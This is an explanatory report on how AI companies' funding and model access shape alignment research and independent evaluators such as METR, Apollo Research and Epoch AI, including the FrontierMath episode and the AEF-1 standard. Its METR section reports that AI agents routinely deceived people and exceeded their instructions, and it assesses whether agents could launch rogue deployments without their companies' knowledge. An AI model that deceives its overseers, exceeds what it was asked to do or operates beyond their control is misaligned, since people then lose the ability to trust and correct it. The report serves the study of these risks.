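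Companies can also change which results appear by choosing which researchers to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent.

The same could happen with tests of AI models. Imagine that ten researchers use short tests and find hidden bad behaviour in 20% of their studies, while ten others use long tests and find it in 60%. If each researcher publishes one study a year, 8 of the 20 studies, or 40%, report a problem. A company that prefers the short tests then gives the first group enough money to publish three times as much. Now only 12 of 40 studies, or 30%, report a problem, even though every study is truthful.

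Conditions on access give a company more direct control. When Meta worked with academics to study the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. A contract can also keep the funder's name secret, as OpenAI's did for a time when it paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

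*It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) argues that AI companies are building a "patronage system" around access to their models, and predicts that research that doesn't serve the companies' interests will become difficult. This is one mathematician's opinion, and the argument applies less to research that people can do with open-weight models.

The hope of a job at an AI company could influence researchers who have never received its money. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, so a student who wants to do the same has a reason to pick topics Anthropic likes. Such jobs are scarce. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

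Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, because there is no record of papers that nobody wrote. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) pointed to the Vector Institute in Toronto, which got about a third of its money from industry and kept largely quiet about ethical problems its funders had caused. They acknowledged that the funding might not be the reason.

The evidence from medicine is somewhat better. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* summarises a review of 36 studies on how sponsors affect research agendas. Ten of the studies questioned researchers, most of whom knew that sponsorship could influence their goals. Seven used companies' internal records and found that the companies had tried to steer whole areas of research towards topics that suited their legal and political positions.

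### What sponsorship does in medicine

The main analysis of sponsored medical studies is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

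The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias.

This comparison can't prove that money changed the results, since companies may sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

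Most of this effect came from selective publication. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller among trials whose sponsors had registered them in advance. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference in selective reporting, but they checked for missing outcomes within studies, which can't detect unpublished trials.

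Sponsors also affect which questions researchers ask. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects funded by food companies. About 40% of the projects examined lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and only 10% examined highly processed food.

### Which of these effects could occur in alignment research?

Publication bias is the most likely way for company money to distort what researchers report, because many experiments on AI models are cheap to repeat and journals seldom require researchers to register them. If a company pays for 20 tests of a safeguard that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one success is 64%. The safeguard will look effective if only the successful tests are published.

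Researchers can also choose a weak comparison. Oostrom found that drug companies tended to test their products against worse drugs, and an AI researcher could test a new safety method against a poorly tuned older one.

Researchers also choose how strict their statistical tests are. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's researchers used a lenient p-value threshold of 0.1 when they measured benefits to users' well-being. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect.) A study of possible political harms found an effect on votes with a p-value of 0.015. Its researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076, so they didn't count the effect as significant. It would have counted under the 0.1 threshold. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they make benefits easier to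 find than harms.

Mathematical work is less vulnerable to funders' influence. ARC's proof about random networks is right or wrong no matter who paid for it, although a funder can still influence which theorems people try to prove. In other alignment research, it isn't always clear which result a company would prefer. A finding that its model is safe helps sales, but a finding that all advanced models can deceive people may help its safety team get more staff.

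Researchers have only begun to measure how alignment papers report their results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lays out a plan to check at least 30 papers for five reporting practices, starting with a pilot of ten. It found that alignment papers do best at stating their limitations but rarely report uncertainty in a structured way. The plan sorts papers by subfield, not by funder, so it won't show whether company money affects reporting.

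### How common are ties to companies?

Abdalla and Abdalla examined the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. At Berkeley the figure was 18 of 45 (40%), the lowest share of the four universities.

The other 118 professors had not published enough information, so the true share across the four universities could have been anywhere from 29% to 73%.

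Ties were even more common among professors who had written about AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 19 had received company grants or awards. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie. But this measure gives one old internship as much weight as ten years of grants, and it can't show whether anyone's research changed.

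Another influential study, by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, compared the resources of industry and universities. As Eastwood reported for MIT's business school, it found that industry had more computing power and data, which also made it easier to hire talent. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

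Both studies describe the field before ChatGPT. By 2024, industry was producing 90% of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Newer studies give very different figures for company involvement in research, depending on what they count. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, instead counted language-processing papers with at least one author from industry. These made up 28% of the total, and more than a third in 2024.

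Company-funded papers also attract more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of them were highly cited between 2018 and 2022, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies may fund better researchers or give them better computers, so the money itself may not explain the gap.

Acknowledgements probably leave out many ties to companies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Only 20% of the articles disclosed a link to a company that owns a social media platform, but public records showed that 49% had one through recent funding, joint work or employment.

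Even that figure is probably too low. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records contained only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

Articles with company ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This fits the worry that companies draw attention away from their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had picked researchers whose interests already suited them.

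Better disclosure would make such studies easier. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties, because links with AI companies have become common. More than 150 people signed their open letter in its first week, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*.

### Do companies and universities study different safety topics?

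*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) directly compares research from five companies and six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 and, with help from an AI model, identified 1,178 about safety and reliability. If half of a paper's authors worked at one institution, that institution got credit for half a paper.

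The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. The universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for their safety work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to risks that arise when people use the models. Papers containing these words made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The table shows five of the subjects, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

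| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on misinformation and medicine, but twice as much on false answers and coding errors. Avoiding embarrassing subjects doesn't easily explain this pattern on its own. Companies may concentrate on the faults they have to fix to sell their products. But the counts are small, and a few papers that use different words could change the pattern.

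In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Human feedback also makes chatbots more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to study it.

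Only two papers were about designing systems to be safe from the start, which is CHAI's approach. One was about deliberately creating models that misbehave to study them, and none was about the safety of AI systems that interact with each other. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more in these three areas, so progress might be slow without outside money.

Their prediction may have been too pessimistic about interacting AI systems, since Google DeepMind helped fund a $10 million call for research on that subject in 2026. Companies' interests can change as their products do, so a topic they neglect now may not need philanthropic money for long.

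Strauss and colleagues compared companies' own staff with university researchers, and Delaney and colleagues looked only at the companies' papers. A company can have different interests from a professor without influencing the professor. A study of the effect of grants would have to compare professors who take company money with similar professors who don't.

If company money pulls outside researchers towards the companies' interests, it probably draws people into alignment from other areas of AI safety. Within alignment, it would favour methods that improve current products over work like CHAI's or ARC's.

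### Other explanations

Researchers may choose the same topics as a company because they share its beliefs. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about existential risk shaped research in the companies and later spread to universities through centres such as CHAI. But MIRI was writing about how to give machines the right values by 2001, long before any of today's frontier AI companies existed. Two of the advisers who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2016 later co-founded Anthropic. These ideas also spread from nonprofits to companies, so a topic's popularity in both is weak evidence that company money promoted it.

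Access to models and data explains part of the pattern. Universities don't have the companies' records of how people use chatbots, so they can't easily study the harms that result. The companies have those records, yet they published a smaller share of papers on such harms. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies keep the data private because they fear lawsuits and competitors.

Access to company data can also redirect researchers who take no money. Social media companies gave outsiders some data about what users did, but little about how the platforms chose what to show them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this forced researchers to concentrate on users.

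Hiring can make company and university researchers differ in what they study, even if nobody changes topic. Suppose universities have 50 researchers who study alignment and 50 who study bias, and companies hire 30 of the alignment researchers. Alignment's share of the university group falls from 50% to 29%, while everyone the companies hired works on alignment.

AI academics who move permanently to industry also write 65% fewer papers a year on average, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Paper counts therefore underestimate how much research companies do, and may miss whole topics that companies prefer to keep private.

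These explanations could account for much of the difference that Strauss and colleagues found, but grants could also have an effect.

### The case for company money

Company money may pay for research that would not otherwise happen. OpenAI's gift to the UK's Alignment Project, for example, may have paid for about a dozen extra projects. The applicants wrote their proposals before OpenAI joined, so they couldn't have tailored them to please it.

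This argument is weaker if a foundation would have paid for the same projects. Coefficient's main limit is staff time, so it might have funded some of them given time to assess them. In that case, the company mostly provided the money sooner, which still matters to a researcher whose grant is about to end.

Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. In April 2025, Anthropic described how people had used its Claude models to develop malware, commit recruitment fraud and run networks of fake accounts for political influence. It has also published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

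These publications show that companies release some unflattering research, but not how much they withhold. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, according to leaked documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite. Both cases involve employees, and an outside researcher whose grant has no conditions on publication is much freer to report bad news, although she may worry about her next grant.

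### How to settle the question

The most convincing study would randomise who pays. A fund could choose projects on merit, then draw lots to decide whether a company or a foundation pays for each one. All the researchers would receive the same terms, know who was paying them and register their plans in advance. A few years later, reviewers who didn't know who had funded each project would compare the projects' topics, results and conclusions, including unpublished work.

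Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half of the foundation's projects produced results that favoured AI companies, and company money had as big an effect as Cochrane found in medicine. The study would need about 200 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Alignment Project's first round funded only 60 projects, so several funders would have to take part.

Researchers could apply Oostrom's method to tests of particular AI models at much lower cost. They could compare tests of the same model by teams with different funders, and ask the teams for their unpublished results.

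Neither approach would measure how companies choose topics and people, because that happens before the research starts. The Alignment Project may already have evidence on this, because UK AISI let the project's funders score applications. If companies did so, AISI could compare their scores with those of the independent experts. If companies consistently scored some topics or people higher than the experts did, that would show which research the companies prefer to fund.

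## How do evaluators that need company access protect their independence?

An evaluator can refuse a company's money, but it can't judge an unreleased model unless the company cooperates. Only the company has the model, its training records and the employees who know how the company uses it. A company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next or invite a more lenient evaluator.

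METR, which split off from ARC, has had both poor and good access. The team tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI didn't provide the final version or let the team train the model further, which can bring out hidden abilities. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, so METR later asked people not to call this work an audit.

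By October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish its results. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

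Access also limits what an evaluator's staff can say. METR tells employees to rely only on public information when commenting on a company. They may repeat a specific METR finding, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model that can do some task. Companies are probably more willing to share secrets with an evaluator that has such rules, but the people who know most about unreleased models have to be careful about correcting a company's public claims.

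### Three policies on company money

The table compares the rules in METR's description of itself, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Funders*. METR and Apollo also have fuller conflict-of-interest policies.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies for work | Refuses it | Generally asks for market value, never dependent on the result | Accepts it, and aims to charge at least what consultants do |
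| Grants and donations | None from AI companies or frontier company employees | None from companies it tests or expects to test | No stated ban, but no AI company among its listed donors |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Conflicts among staff | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest | Takes anyone with a financial interest off the evaluation | No stated rule |
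| Control over results | Publishes its assessments | Refuses work that would misrepresent its research | Looks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish |
| Disclosure of funding | Names many of its donors | No client list in its published norms | Lists donations from $70,000 and contracts from $30,000 |

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. METR also refuses donations directed by frontier company employees, so they can't get round the ban on their donations by giving through someone else.

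The exception is free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. METR describes its use of them as significant, and spends them on research and engineering as well as evaluations. It has not published their value, but if they were worth $1 million a year, replacing them would have cost about 12% of what METR spent in 2024. METR could buy tokens for models that companies sell, but it would still need the companies' permission to use models that aren't for sale.

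The best objection to METR's policy is that refusing money leaves other ties in place. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Readers can take that disclosure into account, but they can't tell from it how much to discount METR's reports. METR works from Constellation, the same Berkeley centre that hosts fellows from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges noted that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR's public summary includes no comparable rule.

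Apollo chose to charge for its work because it wants AI testing to become an established industry in which clients pay evaluators fairly. It describes this as an arrangement until something better is available. Charging market prices also means that donors don't subsidise tests for some of the world's richest companies, an advantage Apollo doesn't mention. The ban on other grants also makes sense, since a company could use an unrelated gift to reward a favourable report.

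But even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, its chance of being hired again might. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $300,000 a year, and a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing that contract. Publishing the report would then cost the evaluator an average of $90,000 a year in lost fees.

Apollo's published rules also leave some gaps. In December 2025, the month after Apollo published them, the Frontier Model Forum named it as a recipient of a grant from the AI Safety Fund. A pooled fund isn't a company that Apollo tests, so the grant may comply with the rules even though AI companies supplied part of the money. Product sales are neither grants nor investments, so it is also unclear whether the rules allow Apollo to sell Watcher, its monitoring product, to a company whose models it tests.

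Epoch AI mostly measures trends in AI, so it has more uses for company contracts than an organisation that only tests for dangers. It has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for government agencies and investment firms. Epoch prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, because they can tell it which questions matter. It spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research.

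Contracts also give Epoch some income that doesn't come from its main donor, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving supplied about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists amounts. Epoch doesn't publish the value of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one company.

Editorial independence is one of six factors Epoch considers before taking on a partner, but it covers only work that Epoch can publish. A client may still own the data or insist on secrecy. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which it says will give it more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters most. That is sensible planning, but Epoch could gain if its findings made investors more optimistic. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, so the gain from any one report would probably be small.

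### What happened with FrontierMath

Epoch's agreement with OpenAI over FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows that an evaluator can keep control of what it publishes and still lose people's trust. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI agreed to pay.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and would own them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch has not published the price, but one reader used its job advertisements to estimate it at between $400,000 and $2 million.

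More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed secrecy agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, most people believed that only Epoch would hold the questions and run the tests. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. It had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's role, but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

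That day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't mention there that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions to most of them. The LessWrong post appeared the following month, and Fortune (2025) identified its author as an Epoch contractor.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what data OpenAI could see. But Epoch later said the contract had not stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms therefore explain only part of the secrecy.

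OpenAI could use its access to the problems to train a model on them, though Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to. It could also test many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. Several readers worried more about this use, because a promise not to train on the problems might not rule it out. Some contributors may also have thought they were helping to warn people about powerful AI, and would have refused to help a company build it.

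Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access raised o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but wouldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the problems. This result doesn't show whether access raised the earlier score, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a different set of problems.

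Epoch's main remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, which would still own the problems and see the questions. If access to the solutions for the other 250 had helped, a model should do worse on these 50. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. For a model that solves about 25% of both sets, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points.

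Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose such agreements publicly. It lists its contracts on its website partly because of that promise. Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI, and the 2026 list includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program to check answers to a newer set of unsolved problems, both for OpenAI.

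Epoch had the right to publish any score it measured, including one that was bad for OpenAI. This editorial independence couldn't prevent the damage, because the contract gave OpenAI the data and let it decide when its role would become public.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies that build them could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR calls this a rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used AI agents in their own work. Companies also told METR privately about cases in which agents had misbehaved, and a METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic.

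These close relationships made the report more informative. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR says its access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

METR's report was unflattering even though the companies cooperated. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions on hard tasks, and it warned that rogue deployments would become much harder to stop in the coming months.

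But METR relied on the companies for much of its evidence, including written statements about how they had trained their models. Such statements are weaker evidence than the training records. A company has little reason to lie to an evaluator that might later find out, but it can choose its words carefully or leave out facts that METR doesn't know to ask about.

Voluntary participation can also bias an evaluator's findings about the industry, especially if companies can withdraw without anyone outside knowing. Suppose an evaluator invites six companies, and the two with the worst practices drop out after seeing the first results. A report on the remaining four could be accurate and still give readers too favourable a picture of the industry. Drug companies create the same bias when they don't publish disappointing trials. An evaluator could reduce it by announcing at the start which companies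 it has invited and later reporting which dropped out. Some companies might then refuse to join, so the evaluator would have to weigh the benefits of disclosure against the loss of participants.

The *Progress Report* also states that METR now wants to assess a company's overall use of AI at regular intervals, whereas evaluators have usually assessed one model at the time of its release. This change could make selection harder, because outsiders could see when a company had skipped a report.

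### The AEF-1 standard

The Frontier Risk Report was an early use of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard, titled in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

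Two of its conditions concern independence most directly. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that bear on the evaluation. On the checklist, for instance, evaluators report whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. They must also disclose any shares that a competitor holds in them.

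The Forum went further in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. More than 100 people signed it, including Stuart Russell. The signatories want these evaluators to have:

- No frontier AI company as an owner, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on their findings.
- The same access as the company's senior staff who do comparable work.
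- The right to publish their findings, after a time-limited process in which the company can ask for cuts only to protect a few interests such as security and privacy.
- Protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The last condition addresses the weakness in Apollo's model, since an evaluator with guaranteed funding can afford to lose a client. But the letter has no legal force, and its signatories describe AEF-1 as only one example of the rules the field needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could also require evaluators to rotate, because people who return to the same company for years may become too comfortable with it.

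Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed company ties in social media research, thinks AEF-1 is far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that the checklist asks only about current jobs. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, before the company listed its shares, one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. The checklist answer was still "No" because the evaluator didn't work for Anthropic at the time. Another METR researcher worked on the Frontier Risk Report after leaving OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

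METR did disclose the job talks with Anthropic elsewhere in its assessment, which is where Bak-Coleman learned of them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may also cover recent jobs, even without a specific question about them. But a reader who looks only at the checklist could miss a disclosure made elsewhere, and the evaluator decides what is relevant. The journal *PNAS* instead treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

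Another gap is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would still allow the evaluation. The investment doesn't prove that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

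Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. This can happen without the company making a threat or signing anything, so a better checklist wouldn't prevent it. Only a reliable source of access would remove the incentive.

People from the organisations the standard applies to also helped write it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to a group that includes people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which have all used AEF-1 or say they follow it. They know the practical difficulties better than outsiders do, but they have an interest in rules they can meet.

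Outsiders would struggle to check compliance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects using the AEF-1 standard. Its researchers had to judge independence from visible signs because the contracts were secret. They also found that the standard fitted some projects imperfectly, since the Forum had designed it for outside tests of developers' own systems.

### How financial auditing differs

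Companies pay the accountants who audit them, so an evaluation isn't automatically worthless if the company being evaluated pays for it. But financial auditors have protections that AI evaluators mostly lack. US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts. A company can change its auditor, but it can't avoid an audit by refusing access to its books.

American law also separates auditors from the managers they check. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee. The law bars the auditor from selling the same client many kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand the account to someone else after five years. A public regulator inspects the auditor's work. Congress introduced or tightened most of these rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about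 $25 million from auditing the company and about $27 million from other work for it.

Having few clients also makes it harder for an evaluator to stay independent. A large accounting firm has thousands, so it can usually survive losing one. An AI evaluator has only a handful of frontier companies to work with, and each can cut off a large part of the evaluator's income or evidence. METR's policy protects its income from this pressure but not its access. Apollo's policy leaves both exposed, though its contracts may at least make the terms of access clear.

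Some reformers want companies to keep funding evaluations but stop paying evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first contributors together. An evaluator could then criticise a company without losing that company's fee. But the Forum belongs to the companies, and its AI Safety Fund seems to be winding down, so evaluators would need some assurance that the money would last. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

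Governments can force a company to hand over an unreleased model, which neither a fund nor a clearinghouse can do, and the European Union has begun to spell out how. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules on the access that the European Commission could demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The rules cover the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. METR or Apollo could not use these powers on their own authority, but an evaluator working for the Commission would have less reason to worry about whether the company liked its last report.

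## Is philanthropy independent when donors hold shares in AI companies?

Groups that refuse company money, such as METR, depend mostly on philanthropy. But many of the field's philanthropists have invested in AI companies. In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a nonprofit now called Macroscopic) also took part.

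Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic get most of their money from these investors. The four funders together expected to give about 64% of the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders planned for 2026. Including the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, raises this to about 77%. Some of the investors may have sold or given away their shares since 2021, so the percentage that depends on AI share prices today may be lower.

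### How shares become charitable money

A founder who promises to give away shares keeps them until the donation. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. They get a tax deduction immediately and can't take the gift back, but can wait years before recommending who should receive the money. Early investors can do the same, or sell their shares and donate the cash. A foundation can own part of a company and sell shares when it needs money for grants.

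Anthropic priced its share offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day but had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The table shows what the main charitable promises were worth at that closing price. The employee figures come from estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

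| Source | Value | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Anthropic has transferred the shares but set no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21B | Many employees can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $49B | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $118B | Recipients and dates undecided, and most shares may be locked until November 2027 |

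Anthropic still controls the shares in the first row because it owns the Public Benefit Fund. The company has promised more details of how it will run the fund.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. If a longer-serving employee donates 1,000 shares, charities receive 4,000, worth about $350,000.

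Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, October 2026) used the last private share price, which was much lower. These sums will keep changing. A 10% fall in the share price would take about $14 billion off the first three rows, nearly eight times what the main funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

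Anthropic has committed much smaller sums to particular uses. It promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local causes. It has also promised $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits and $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs, but none of these three commitments funds alignment research.

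Nobody knows how much of the larger sums will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. If 5% of the sums in the table's first three rows went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get about $720 million a year, or almost 40% of its expected 2026 funding. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

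### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Later share sales may have reduced that percentage. The foundation also appoints the company's board, so it both controls OpenAI and shares in its profits.

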